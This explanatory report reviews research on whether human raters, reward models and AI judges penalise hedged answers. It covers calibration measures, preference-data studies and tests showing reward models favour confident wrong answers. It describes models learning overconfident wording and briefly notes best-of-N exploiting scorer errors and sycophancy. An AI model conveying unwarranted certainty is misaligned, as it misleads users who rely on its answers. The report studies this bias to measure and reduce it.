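# Does selecting AI answers for judged quality select against honest expressions of uncertainty?

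## What is an honest expression of uncertainty, and where are answers selected?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can give many different answers to the same question. Developers use this by having a person or a program compare several answers and keep the one judged best. The chosen answers go to users or become material for further training, and the rest are discarded. Judges assess an answer's wording along with its content, and some of that wording signals how sure the model is. If judges like confident wording, selection could remove honest statements of doubt without anyone intending it.

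Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, collected wordings of doubt for questions like this one: how old was the pianist Ken Noda when President Reagan and Nancy Reagan invited him to perform at the White House? The correct answer is 20. A model could give it in three ways:

- a plain answer: "Ken Noda was 20."
- a hedged answer: "I'm not sure, but I think Ken Noda was 20."
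- an assertive answer: "Ken Noda was definitely 20."

All three answers make the same correct claim, but if the model is right 60% of the time on questions of this kind, only the hedged one is honest. The assertive answer conveys far more than 60% confidence, and so does the plain one, because readers take an unmarked statement as confident. Models also use unmarked statements to express confidence. When Tao and colleagues prompted for "high confidence" versions of the Noda answer, eight of the ten sentences in their printed example stated the age without a word like "exactly".

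A hedge can also be too weak or too strong, and words express confidence imprecisely. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) matches hedge phrases to ranges of probability, using a meta-analysis of how people read 35 expressions. But readers differ a lot. Tao and colleagues consider both 30% and 70% reasonable readings of "I believe the answer is apple". So an honest hedge is one that conveys roughly the right probability.

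### Three carriers of confidence

Researchers infer a model's confidence from token probabilities, stated numbers, or wording. A model computes a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) it writes, and researchers combine these into a score for the whole answer, which users normally don't see. A stated number is an explicit estimate, such as "I am 60% sure". Wording includes hedges and markers of certainty, like those in the Noda example. Studies often mix up these measures, but a finding about one may not hold for another.

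Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, show that the token probability of an answer can change greatly with the text before it. Using five open models and four question sets, they kept each answer and the model's stated probability fixed and varied the text before the answer when they measured its token probability. The token probability averaged 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, this change reversed whether the stated probability or the token probability looked better calibrated.

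According to *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026), confidence expressed in numbers or wording may reflect a learned style of communication rather than the model's real state. This matters for selection because a judge who sees only the text can reward the style directly.

### Calibration and how to score it

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. If it has 70% confidence in each answer in a large batch, about 70% of them should be right. A model is overconfident when its stated or implied confidence is higher than the share of its answers that are correct.

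The usual summary is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts answers into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, ignores the sign, and averages the gaps with each group weighted by its size:

ECE = Σ (group size ÷ total) × |accuracy − confidence|

If a model gives 50 answers with 90% stated confidence and gets 40 right (80%), then gives another 50 with 60% stated confidence and gets 20 right (40%), the gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.10 and 0.20. Each group is half of the answers, so ECE = 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.15.

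For each answer, the Brier score squares the difference between the stated probability of being right and the outcome, which is 1 for right and 0 for wrong. It then averages the squares, so lower is better. If the true chance of being right is p and the model states q, the expected score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). Only the first term depends on q, and it is zero when q = p, so stating the true probability gives the best expected score. A scoring formula with this property is called a proper scoring rule, and the Brier score is the standard example.

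The two measures can disagree badly, as three ways of labelling those 100 answers show:

| Confidence stated for the two groups | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60% | 0.15 | 0.225 |
| 80% and 40% (the true rates) | 0 | 0.200 |
| 60% on every answer | 0 | 0.240 |

Putting 60% on everything gives a perfect ECE, since 60 of the 100 answers are right, and the worst Brier score of the three.

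ECE is still the figure most papers report, and it can be used to compare the different ways a single model expresses confidence. Tao and colleagues compared wording with stated numbers, using a small model trained on human ratings to convert hedging language into a number. In their results, the error of a model's stated numbers was a poor guide to the error of its wording. For GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, ECE was 0.48 for wording and 0.29 for stated numbers. On NQ-Open, a set of easier questions, the order reversed, with 0.25 for wording and 0.32 for numbers. Instructing Claude Sonnet 4 to hedge when uncertain reduced its wording error on SimpleQA from 0.54 to 0.20, while its stated numbers, which were elicited with a separate prompt, had an error of 0.49.

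### Why hedging everything is not honest either

The last row of the table shows the problem with hedging every answer. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) uses the same example of a model that is right 60% of the time and always gives a confidence of 0.6. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't separate right answers from wrong ones. If a model puts "I'm not sure, but I think" before both Ken Noda's age and the capital of France, the reader can't tell which one to look up. The hedge is also untrue for the capital of France, because the model will answer Paris twenty times if asked twenty times.

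That thought underlies a measure from an earlier paper. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, presented at the language-processing conference EMNLP, compare two quantities for each claim in an answer. Decisiveness is the probability a reader would give the claim judging only by how the answer puts it. Confidence is the model's consistency: they sample 20 more answers to the same question and compute the share that do not contradict the claim. Then

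faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − confidence|,

averaged over the claims. Say 12 of 20 fresh answers agree that Noda was 20, so confidence is 0.6. A plain answer, with decisiveness near 1, scores about 0.6. A hedge that readers take as 60% scores 1. Put the same hedge on Paris, where all 20 samples agree, and the score drops to 0.6 again. So the measure penalises too much hedging as well as too little.

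To compare models, the 2024 paper by Yona and colleagues averages this score over evenly spread levels of confidence. A model that always answers decisively scores 0.5. The GPT and Gemini models of the time scored between 0.51 and 0.70, and they produced no hedges without a special instruction. By the formula, a model that hedged every answer at even odds would score 0.75, higher than any of them. Because blanket hedging can raise the average, one also has to check that the model hedges on the answers it is unsure of. In 2024, hedging correlated only weakly with the models' uncertainty.

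In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested whether hedges such as "perhaps" have reliable meanings when models use them, even if people mean something else by them. They computed the average consistency behind each hedge phrase a model used, across 13 models and 11 datasets. Mostly, the phrases did not have reliable meanings, because their values were close together within a dataset and shifted between datasets. Models did rank the phrases in a fairly stable order across datasets, but much of that stability came from the difference between unhedged sentences and hedged ones. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, the rank correlation for Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27. The presence of a hedge seems to carry more information than the choice of hedge, so it is reasonable to count answers simply as hedged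 or plain.

Consistency is an imperfect proxy for the chance of being right. A model may give the same wrong answer twenty times, and stating it without hedging perfectly matches the model's own confidence. Yona and colleagues call such cases "honest mistakes". The proxy works best for pretrained models, which have learned only to predict text. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) grouped sampled answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one, and took the share of the largest group as confidence. That share matched accuracy well for pretrained models answering in a word or a sentence, but it is less dependable after further training.

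A model could also avoid false confidence by declining to answer, but it would then withhold many correct answers. In a simulation with a confidence signal of typical quality, Yona and colleagues found that cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% by abstaining meant discarding 52% of the correct answers. Hedges matter because they let the reader keep those answers with a warning attached.

### Where selection happens

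Answers can be selected at several points between a model's first draft and what a user reads. In this report, "base model" means the model whose outputs are being selected, as it was before that selection.

The oldest point at which answers are selected is the rater comparison, in which a person sees a question with two answers and picks the better one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in their statistical survey of the field, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain that this method is appealing because comparing two answers is much easier than writing an ideal one.

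People are slow and expensive, so developers train a reward model on their choices. It gives each answer a single quality score r, usually by way of the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Training adjusts the scores until the formula fits the raters' choices as well as possible. If two answers have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. As the gap grows, the higher-scoring answer's chance approaches 100%. Correctness, tone, length and hedging all affect the same score, so if raters dislike hedges, a hedge can lower an answer's score just as a factual error can.

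A language-model judge is a general model prompted to do the rater's job. It can grade one answer at a time (pointwise) or choose between two (pairwise). The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a family of Japanese and English models, describes a typical pointwise judge. The judge, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, scores helpfulness from 1 to 10 based on usefulness, relevance, correctness, depth, creativity and specificity, but not calibration.

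Best-of-N sampling uses a reward model or judge to select answers while the chatbot is running. The chatbot generates N answers, the reward model or judge scores them, and the user sees only the top one. The chatbot itself does not change. Liu and colleagues point out that a larger N makes it easier to find answers that exploit the scorer's errors.

Selection can also decide what a model learns from. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes rejection sampling, in which developers sample several answers, keep the best, and fine-tune the model on them. The LLM-jp-4 team filtered more strictly. Their judge rated each training answer from 1 to 5 on accuracy, fluency, detail, relevance and overall quality, and the team kept only answers that scored 5 on every scale. Under a rule like this, even a judge's slight bias against hedging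 could exclude an answer, since losing one point on any scale removes it. The team also filtered web text by judged quality, giving zero weight to the documents with the lowest scores for educational value.

The last point of selection is preference training, which changes the model's weights so that it produces more answers like the ones selected. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model generates answers, a reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains on pairs, raising the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. For LLM-jp-4, the judge scored four answers per question, and the best and worst answers formed a pair if the best scored above 6 and the gap was at least 2.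 This produced 154,561 pairs for the smaller model. OLMo 3, an open model family, used 125,000 pairs judged by a GPT model, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026). It used another 125,000 pairs without a judge, automatically choosing a large model's answer over a small model's.

In the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, gpt-oss-120b wrote most of the fine-tuning answers, filtered them, and then scored the candidates for the preference pairs, so any bias it has for or against hedging affects the data at all three stages. To guard against the known problem of length bias, the team dropped pairs in which one answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other. Their recipe for the pairs has no similar safeguard for expressions of doubt.

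### What counts as selecting against honest uncertainty

A drop in hedging after selection does little by itself to show that selection penalizes hedging. Suppose the model words the stronger fifty of the 100 answers above plainly and hedges the weaker fifty. Keeping only the correct answers leaves forty plain ones and twenty hedged ones, so the hedged share falls from 50% to 33%, although wording played no part in the choice.

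Correctness can also make raters appear to favor caution. Liu and colleagues report a real comparison in which someone asked who the president of South Africa is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and recommended checking a current source. The rater preferred the cautious answer, but it was also the correct one, so the choice is no evidence of a preference for caution.

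From here on, selection therefore counts as working against honest uncertainty if, with correctness held fixed, answers with justified hedges are selected less often than unhedged ones. A fall in hedging that comes from choosing better answers does not count. The cleanest experiment changes only the wording of an answer and records which version the selector keeps. It also has to establish that the hedge was justified, because rejecting an unjustified hedge, such as "I think Paris is the capital of France", makes the selected answers more honest.

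## Do people rate confident answers higher than hedged ones?

People usually rate confident answers higher than hedged ones, but the gap is modest. Some of the gap is fair, because hedged answers are wrong more often than unhedged ones. Raters also seem to object to some kinds of hedge much more than to others.

### Confident tone hides factual errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, varied the tone of AI answers to test how it affected people's judgments of them. They had five language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. Hidden instructions told the models to be cautious and uncertain, "as if you are unfamiliar with the topic", for some answers, and authoritative and persuasive for others. One group of crowdworkers scored overall quality from 1 to 5, a second marked errors, and a third rated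 how assertive each answer was. The crowdworkers covered 1,500 answers, and the researchers checked 300 themselves. The researchers use "assertive" to mean any confident tone, so a plain answer can count as assertive without a word like "definitely".

The table gives the share of answers with a factual error, leaving out refusals to answer:

| Hidden instruction | Reported by crowdworkers | Found by the researchers |
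|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Be authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers wrongly ranked the types of answer by error rate in exactly the reverse of the order the researchers found, reporting the fewest errors in the authoritative answers and the most in the cautious ones. They reported an error rate of 2.2% for the authoritative answers, about one eleventh of the researchers' 24.6%, but more than half the researchers' rate for the cautious ones. The researchers' rates are rough, because the experiment also varied the complexity of the language and they checked only 300 answers, about 60 per instruction. But sampling error can't plausibly explain the size of the gap for the authoritative answers.

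The quality scores are harder to interpret. Cautious answers got the lowest scores, and across all answers assertiveness and quality correlated at 0.68. But good answers may sound more assertive, and the instruction to be cautious also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%. Some of the remaining answers missed the point, which would justify low scores regardless of hedging. For example, when asked how to make sloe gin, Cohere's Command 52B model responded with a disclaimer about its limited knowledge of the drink and instructions for making regular gin.

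Raters probably fall back on tone because checking facts takes longer than noticing tone. The crowdworkers had instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but they earned 60 pence per pair of answers. At the median pay of about £13 an hour, that works out to roughly three minutes to check two answers for seven types of error. They also agreed less about factual errors than about refusals, which are obvious at a glance.

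Raters' general impressions of an answer also affect how they judge its specific qualities. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer that a model had written for a different prompt. They correctly called these answers irrelevant but also reported more factual errors in them, even though switching the prompt doesn't change whether an answer's facts are true.

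*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) connects this kind of behaviour to decades of survey research, which found that people with no real opinion often form one on the spot from whatever is salient. The paper is mainly about value-laden questions, and it accepts that raters have real preferences when one answer is clearly better. But a rater who can't check a factual answer seems to be in a similar position to someone with no real opinion. The rater still has to choose, and how confident each answer sounds is one of the few things they can easily see.

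Hosking and colleagues also found some evidence that training on human preferences makes models more assertive. At the same rated quality, Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Command 52B, which Cohere fine-tuned on preference scores without RLHF. The researchers called this evidence preliminary because the two models differ in many other ways. Command 52B's results also show that an answer can score well without sounding especially assertive.

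### How much hedges lose in preference data

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for the same bias in data developers had already used for training. They counted hedges and markers of certainty in four preference datasets, including Anthropic's "Helpful and Harmless" conversations (HH-RLHF) and OpenAI's comparisons of summaries. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of the chosen texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones. Markers of certainty were also slightly rarer in chosen texts, at 2.72% against 2.95%. At these rates, a text with a hedge was chosen about 47% of the time and a text with a marker of certainty about 48%, where 50% would mean no preference.

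Comparisons within pairs gave a somewhat larger effect. Raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than assertive ones. But they chose plain texts 9% more often than assertive ones, so Zhou and colleagues conclude that annotators are biased against uncertainty but not in favor of certainty. They found the same bias against hedges in a reward model trained on these datasets, and they attribute much of chatbots' overconfident wording to preference training.

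However, the hedged texts may have been worse. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) measured how often models hedge without being asked to, and found that 64.0% of hedged answers were wrong, compared with 40.2% of unhedged ones. Suppose a rater judges answers only by correctness, and always judges it accurately. The rater compares a random hedged answer with a random unhedged one, and tosses a coin if both are right or both are wrong. Only the unhedged answer is correct in 0.598 × 0.640 = 38% of such pairs, and only the hedged answer is correct in 0.360 × 0.402 = 14%. Counting half of the ties, the unhedged answer wins 62% of the time, even though the rater ignores hedging.

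That calculation overstates the effect for real comparisons, where both answers address the same question. Models probably hedge more on hard questions, where the unhedged answer is also likely to be wrong. Still, the penalty that Zhou and colleagues measured is small enough that differences in correctness could explain all of it. Neither they nor Hosking and colleagues showed raters the same answer with and without a hedge to rule this out.

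A broader analysis followed in 2026. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, searched seven preference datasets for whatever separates winning answers from losing ones, without deciding in advance what to look for. They trained a small neural network to break down the difference between two answers into 32 features, and had a language model describe each feature in words. They then estimated how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, with length held constant. Several features involve doubt or its absence:

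| Dataset | What the answer does | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Uses cautious, noncommittal framing | −21 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 |
| PRISM | Expresses uncertainty instead of answering | −10 |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions | −8 |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive answer | +8 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Gives a definitive answer instead of hedging or refusing | +9 |
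| PKU-SafeRLHF | Uses tentative language instead of direct statements | +3 |

These effects are mostly larger than the ones in the 2024 paper, but most of the features mix hedging with a failure to answer. An answer can express doubt and still address the question, as in "I'm not sure, but I think Ken Noda was 20." The last feature is the closest to pure hedging, and it associates tentative language with a slightly higher win rate. That result is probably noise, since ten of the dataset's 16 features had larger effects and only seven of the 16 were statistically significant.

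Movva and colleagues also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding problems, so their results are weak evidence of how raters treat hedges on checkable facts. They warn that a model trained on HH-RLHF could learn to avoid expressing any uncertainty, when raters just wanted helpful answers where possible.

### Which hedges people dislike

Raters sometimes favour caution. PRISM's raters had been encouraged to discuss contested topics such as abortion and religion with the models. They marked down both expressions of uncertainty that replaced an answer and definitive opinions, and they penalised answers that declined to take any stance on a controversial topic even more (−14 points). A neutral tone that avoided partisan language gained 9 points. So these raters wanted the model to engage with the question without treating it as settled. In Community Alignment,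 another of the seven datasets, presenting the answer as dependent on the user's circumstances made almost no difference (+1 point).

Psychologists had already found that the form of a hedge matters when the adviser is a person. In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, Gaertig and Simmons ran 11 studies in which 4,806 participants received advice, forecast an uncertain event, and then rated the advice or chose between two advisers. Participants judged advisers who said they were "not sure" less favourably than confident ones, but they did not dislike advisers who gave a range of outcomes, stated a probability, or called one event "more likely" than another. When choosing between an adviser who gave certain advice and one who gave uncertain advice, they were more likely to pick the uncertain one.

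This suggests that people object to advisers who seem to know little, but accept uncertainty when it comes with information. The finding may not fully apply to chatbots, though. Nobody can know the result of a future event, so a probability can be the best possible advice. But Ken Noda's age is a matter of record, so "there's a 60% chance he was 20" reveals that the model doesn't know it.

The kind of hedge chatbots use also matters. The common expressions that Zhou and colleagues collected from GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude models in 2023 included "I think it's" and "Perhaps it's", which are closer to "not sure" than to a probability.

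A later model, GPT-4o, used a different mix of strong and weak wording. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, gave it examples of certain and uncertain wording and asked it to answer multiple-choice questions in the same manner. In English, people judged 42% of its expressions to be strong, about 54% moderate (such as "It is most likely") and only 4% weak (such as "I think"). In Japanese, 59% were weak. Moderate expressions resemble the "more likely" wording that Gaertig and Simmons's participants accepted, so newer models may be writing hedges that raters mind less, although GPT-4o used these expressions because the prompt called for them.

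The most informative hedges give the reason for the doubt, and models rarely write them. *Wrong with Confidence* included questions that lacked a detail needed to answer them. Models answered such questions anyway in 471 cases, and in only 27 of those did they first note the missing context or state their assumption.

Medical graders may come to reward specific hedges over generic ones. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) would give 2 points out of 5 to an answer that hedges generically, for example with "please consult a doctor". An answer would earn 3 if it named the source of the uncertainty, such as a missing chest X-ray. To earn 5, it would have to clearly separate what is established from what is probable, possible or unresolved. The rubric is a proposal, so it is not evidence that doctors already rate answers this way.

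### Rating an answer and relying on it

Raters usually lose nothing when they pick a confident wrong answer, but the mistake may harm a user who relies on that answer. Zhou and colleagues included a penalty for such mistakes in a trivia game about national capitals that few players would know. An AI agent called Marvin offered an answer to each question, and the player either relied on it or chose to look the answer up later.

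In the first version, 25 players saw only the opening words of each answer, such as "I think it's...". They relied on Marvin nearly 90% of the time when the opening was assertive and about as often when it was plain, so they took the absence of a hedge as a sign of confidence. When the opening was hedged, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time.

Three more groups of 25 then played 50 rounds each with full answers and feedback. Players gained a point for relying on a correct answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored zero for looking it up. Half of Marvin's answers were wrong. For the first group, Marvin was assertive when right and hedged when wrong, and players made the correct decision 97% of the time.

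In the second group, five answers in the first 20 rounds were wrong but assertive. Players averaged 76% in the miscalibrated rounds and only 86% in the calibrated ones. They also began to rely more on hedged answers, although these were all wrong. In the third group, five correct answers in the first 20 rounds carried needless hedges. These players did worse in the miscalibrated rounds, at 66%, but reached 98% once the hedges were accurate again. So only the overconfident errors did lasting damage to players' scores. The groups were small, all the participants lived in the United States, and the researchers dropped the worst-performing fifth to remove careless players.

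Later work suggests that reliance varies more than the 90% figure implies. Rathi and colleagues repeated the opening-words version with 45 bilingual speakers each of French, German and Japanese, and also tested everyone in English. Participants relied on assertive answers 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. They also relied on hedged answers more often in Japanese than in English. Japanese speakers routinely use expressions like "I think", so readers may take them as politeness rather than a sign of uncertainty.

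*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) found that people overestimate the accuracy of a model's answers when they read its default explanations. Longer explanations increased people's confidence even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers adjusted the wording to match the model's internal confidence, people's estimates became more accurate, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

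That benefit depends on where the hedges appear. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) compared perfectly placed hedges with hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty, in a task that people worked through turn by turn with an AI partner. When all the wrong turns and none of the correct ones were hedged, people accepted 34% of the wrong turns instead of 59%, and their acceptance of correct turns did not change significantly. When the AI's uncertainty determined the placement, 13 of the 42 hedges were on correct turns. Acceptance of the hedged wrong turns fell from 57% to 41%, but this drop was not statistically significant.

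The hedges that chatbots write unprompted are also a weak signal that an answer is wrong. *Wrong with Confidence* found that models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. An answer's wording scored 0.56 for how well it separated wrong answers from right ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Some people notice when signals of uncertainty are unreliable. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), participants used a language model to answer medical questions, and some saw markings showing how certain the model was. Several found that markings on individual words showed them what to verify. Others noticed that the stated certainty did not always match the quality of the answers and became less willing to base decisions on it.

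## Do reward models penalise hedged answers?

Most of the reward models that researchers have tested penalise hedged answers, and more heavily than the human comparisons would suggest. Reward models are also easier to test than people, because a researcher can score the same answer with and without a hedge and compare the scores. The studies of raters lacked this comparison.

### Early tests

Zhou and colleagues also tested a reward model trained on the preference datasets in which they had counted hedges. The open-source project OpenAssistant had built it from DeBERTa, a small language model. Every question took the form "What is the capital of X?", and the replies used 30 openings common in chatbot answers, such as "I think it's". Replies with plain openings averaged 4.03, those with assertive openings 0.82 and those with hedged openings −1.86.

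Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged openings means the plain one would win 99.7% of the time. Raters' 9% bias against hedged texts corresponds to a gap of less than 0.2. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review of how models put uncertainty into words, interprets the scores as a sign of bias against uncertainty in the human preference data. But that bias seems too small to explain such a large penalty.

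The form of the test may explain some of it. In the datasets, a hedge is usually a few words in a longer text, while here the reward model scored almost nothing but the opening. Assertive openings also scored 3.21 points below plain ones, so more than half of the gap could come from including any marker, whether of doubt or certainty.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested stated numbers instead of wording. They used RewardBench, a benchmark in which each prompt comes with a better ("chosen") answer and a worse ("rejected") one. They added an instruction to state a confidence score, then attached a random score to each answer, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). This gave four test conditions:

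| Condition | What the reward model compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Chosen and rejected answers, with no confidence scores | It usually preferred the chosen answer |
| Confidence reversed | Chosen answer with low confidence, rejected answer with high confidence | It preferred the rejected answer much more often |
| Chosen answer twice | The same chosen answer with high and with low confidence | It consistently preferred high confidence |
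| Rejected answer twice | The same rejected answer with high and with low confidence | It consistently preferred high confidence |

The results held for ArmoRM, a reward model built on Llama 3 8B, and for a Tulu 2 model trained with DPO, whose token probabilities can serve as a reward score. The last condition is the most informative, because high confidence on the chosen answer is reasonable. A good reward model would score a poor answer higher when it expresses low confidence, but these two scored it higher when it expressed high confidence. Added length can't explain the preference, because both versions included a confidence score.

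The bias is not inherent to reward models, however. Leng and colleagues fine-tuned another reward model to favour high confidence on chosen answers and low confidence on rejected ones. Afterwards it preferred low confidence on rejected answers, and it ranked the original answers about as well as before. They suspect that the bias causes chatbots' overconfidence after RLHF. Their test is weaker evidence about ordinary hedges, because it used explicit scores such as "Confidence: 2", which chatbots rarely add to their answers.

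### Five newer reward models

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, tested wording directly. They compared "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X", using both correct and wrong answers. They took the questions from four sets:

- PlausibleQA, factual questions with believable wrong answers
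- BigBench, a mixture of 18 multiple-choice tasks
- GSM8K-MC, school maths problems
- MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects

Four of the five reward models were near the top of the field at the time. Three of these came from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, including Skywork-Llama-8B, which led the RewardBench2 leaderboard. The fourth came from the Allen Institute for AI. The fifth was the older DeBERTa model that Zhou and colleagues had used.

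Fein and colleagues propose that a reward model capable of judging the question should rank the four versions in this order, from best to worst:

1. correct and plain
2. correct and hedged
3. wrong and hedged
4. wrong and plain

The Brier score, where lower is better, gives the same order if readers take the hedge to mean 60% and the plain answer to mean 100%. The correct plain answer scores 0, the correct hedged answer 0.16, the wrong hedged answer 0.36 and the wrong plain answer 1. But the order of the two hedged answers depends on how readers take the hedge. If they read it as 30%, the correct one scores 0.49 and the wrong one 0.09, so a pure measure of calibration would rank the wrong one higher. The reason for ranking the correct one higher would then have to be that being right is valuable in itself.

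The order also allows a reward model to give a correct answer a lower score for hedging, even when the hedge is honest. That can be legitimate, since a plain correct answer is more useful to the reader, so a lower score for a correct hedged answer than for a correct plain one is weak evidence of bias. A lower score for a wrong hedged answer than for an equally wrong plain one is much stronger evidence, because the hedge is justified: it makes the reader less likely to rely on the mistake.

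All five models usually failed this comparison. The middle columns of the table show how often the hedged wrong answer scored higher than the plain wrong answer. A model that followed the proposed order would be near 100%, and one that ignored hedging would be near 50%. The last column shows, in percentage points, how much less often the model picked the correct answer over a plain wrong one when the correct answer was hedged.

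| Reward model | GSM8K-MC | MMLU | PlausibleQA | BigBench | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.7% | 2.4% | 8.3% | 10.0% | 27.1 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 3.3% | 6.1% | 23.9% | 16.8% | 23.1 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 1.8% | 2.9% | 6.0% | 10.3% | 30.6 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 5.6% | 28.3% | 62.6% | 8.5% | 22.6 |
| DeBERTa | 26.7% | 37.6% | 31.2% | 38.9% | 9.4 |

In 19 of the 20 combinations, the model scored the plain wrong answer higher than the hedged correct one more than half the time. Accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 points. For Skywork-Llama-8B on the maths problems, the hedged correct answer beat the plain wrong one only 26.5% of the time, so best-of-N sampling with this scorer could easily select a plain wrong answer over a hedged correct one.

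Skywork-Llama-8B could often distinguish correct answers from wrong ones: the published figures imply that it picked the correct answer in about 73% of the pairs without hedges. Yet it scored the hedged version of a wrong answer above the plain version in at most 10% of cases on any question set. Scoring the plain version higher is consistent with the proposed order if the model mistakes the wrong answer for a correct one, but such mistakes seem too infrequent to explain these results.

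Fein and colleagues also split the questions by whether the reward model had ranked the unhedged answers correctly. When it had, Skywork-Llama-8B preferred the plain version of the correct answer to the hedged version 93% to 100% of the time, depending on the question set, compared with 87% to 100% when it had not. Its penalty for hedging therefore hardly depended on whether it could tell which answer was correct.

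AllenAI-Llama-8B did much better on PlausibleQA. It preferred the plain version 84.6% of the time when it had ranked the answers correctly, but only 23.5% of the time when it had not. A sensible grader would treat hedges in roughly this way, but on the maths problems the model penalised them almost regardless.

The DeBERTa model had the smallest penalty of the five, despite its extreme scores in the earlier test. It barely distinguished correct answers from wrong ones, so it had less accuracy to lose, and this time it scored complete answers. The newer, more accurate models penalised hedges more, so the earlier result was not peculiar to an old model.

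These results come from a single stock hedge, "I'm not entirely sure", which is close to the "not sure" that Gaertig and Simmons's participants disliked in human advisers. A stated probability or a reason for the doubt might score better. The questions were also short and had checkable answers. In a long answer, a hedge may apply to only one of many claims, so it could affect the score much less.

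The hedge also adds seven words, but this extra length is unlikely to be the main reason for the penalty. It could contribute, because the newer models also penalised longer answers, and Fein and colleagues did not test an assertive phrase of similar length. When a correct maths solution grew from about 170 words to about 480, AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy at picking it over a wrong one fell from 81% to 56%. But seven words is a much smaller change, and Leng and colleagues found a preference for confidence without such a difference in length.

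### Removing the hedging direction

Fein and colleagues also found a way to reduce the penalty without retraining the reward model. A reward model converts each answer into a long list of numbers, called activations, and computes the score from the final list. If hedging shifts these numbers in a consistent direction, one can find that direction and remove it:

1. Run the reward model on pairs of answers that differ only in the hedge, and record the activations at the last token. The researchers used 500 questions from each of three question sets and 1,172 from BigBench.
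2. Average the activations for the hedged answers, subtract the average for the plain ones, and scale the result to length 1. This is the hedging direction, p.
3. For a new answer with activations h, measure how far h points along p and subtract that part: h′ = h − α(p·h)p. The strength α is normally 1, which removes all of it.
4. Compute the score from h′ instead of h.

Suppose an answer had only two activations, (3, 1) when plain and (3, 5) when hedged, and its score were the first minus half the second. The plain version would score 2.5 and the hedged version 0.5. The hedging direction is (0, 1), so the edit sets the second activation to zero, and both versions score 3.

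Real activations have thousands of dimensions, and hedging could be spread over many of them. Fein and colleagues trained a simple classifier to use activations to tell hedged answers from plain ones. It scored between 0.81 and 1.00, where 0.5 is guessing. After they removed one direction, a new classifier scored 0.52 to 0.56, so that direction carried most of the information about the hedge. The same approach worked poorly for sycophancy, the tendency to favour answers that agree with the user. Removing a direction for agreement also reduced agreement with users who were right.

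For hedging, the edit recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy. Before the edit, the models lost between 9.4 and 30.6 points when the correct answer was hedged. Afterwards, the change ranged from a loss of 1.8 points to a gain of 3.6. Averaged over the four question sets, the hedged wrong answer won between 46% and 70% of the time after the edit, compared with 5% to 34% before.

That is still closer to ignoring hedges than to following the proposed order, in which the hedged wrong answer would nearly always win. This makes sense because the edit removes information about the hedge but adds none about when hedging is warranted. The edited models kept some sensitivity to correctness. They usually preferred the plain version of a correct answer when they had ranked the unhedged answers correctly, and the hedged version when they had not.

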